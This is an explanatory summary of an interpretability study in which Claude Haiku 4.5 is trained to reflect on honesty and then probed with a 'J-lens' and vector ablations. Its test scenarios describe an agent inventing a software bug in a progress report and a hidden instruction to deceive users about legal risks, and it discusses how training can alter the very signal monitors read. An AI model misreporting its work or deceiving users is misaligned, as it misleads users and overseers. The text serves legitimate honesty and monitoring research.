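If a model reasons with concepts that it could put into words, then training it to talk about certain concepts might change its silent reasoning too. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method called counterfactual reflection training, applied to Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They collected ten thousand tasks, let the model begin each one, and stopped it at a random point.
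2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, such as what the most honest next step would be.
3. The original model wrote an answer with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles from the example and trained the model to give the same answer without them. The training loss covered only the reflection, not the work on the task.

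Neither test asked the model to reflect. In one, the model had to report on its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In the other, the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A second model graded the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (clearly dishonest).

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens while the model read these prompts. To check whether they mattered, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second.

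| Average dishonesty | Invented bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement. In the second, the trained model remained much more honest than the original, so some of the improvement must have come from other changes. Nanda finds the method interesting but doesn't consider it strong evidence for the J-space, because other theories of how language models work could also have led to the method.

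Training changed what the model would say about its situation and also changed the activations that the J-lens measures, so the signal and its summary changed together. Guarantees for signals fixed in advance don't cover this case, which is a problem for anyone reading the summary. The matrix can change too, because J comes from the model's weights.

The behavioural tests show that the new words in the J-space were connected to better behaviour in this case. But the training had rewarded the model for talking about honesty, so finding "honest" in its J-space is weaker evidence of honesty than it would have been before training. Another kind of training might bring the same words into the J-space without making the model behave better. Researchers would have to test the model's behaviour to tell the difference, as they did here, because the word list could look the same in both cases.
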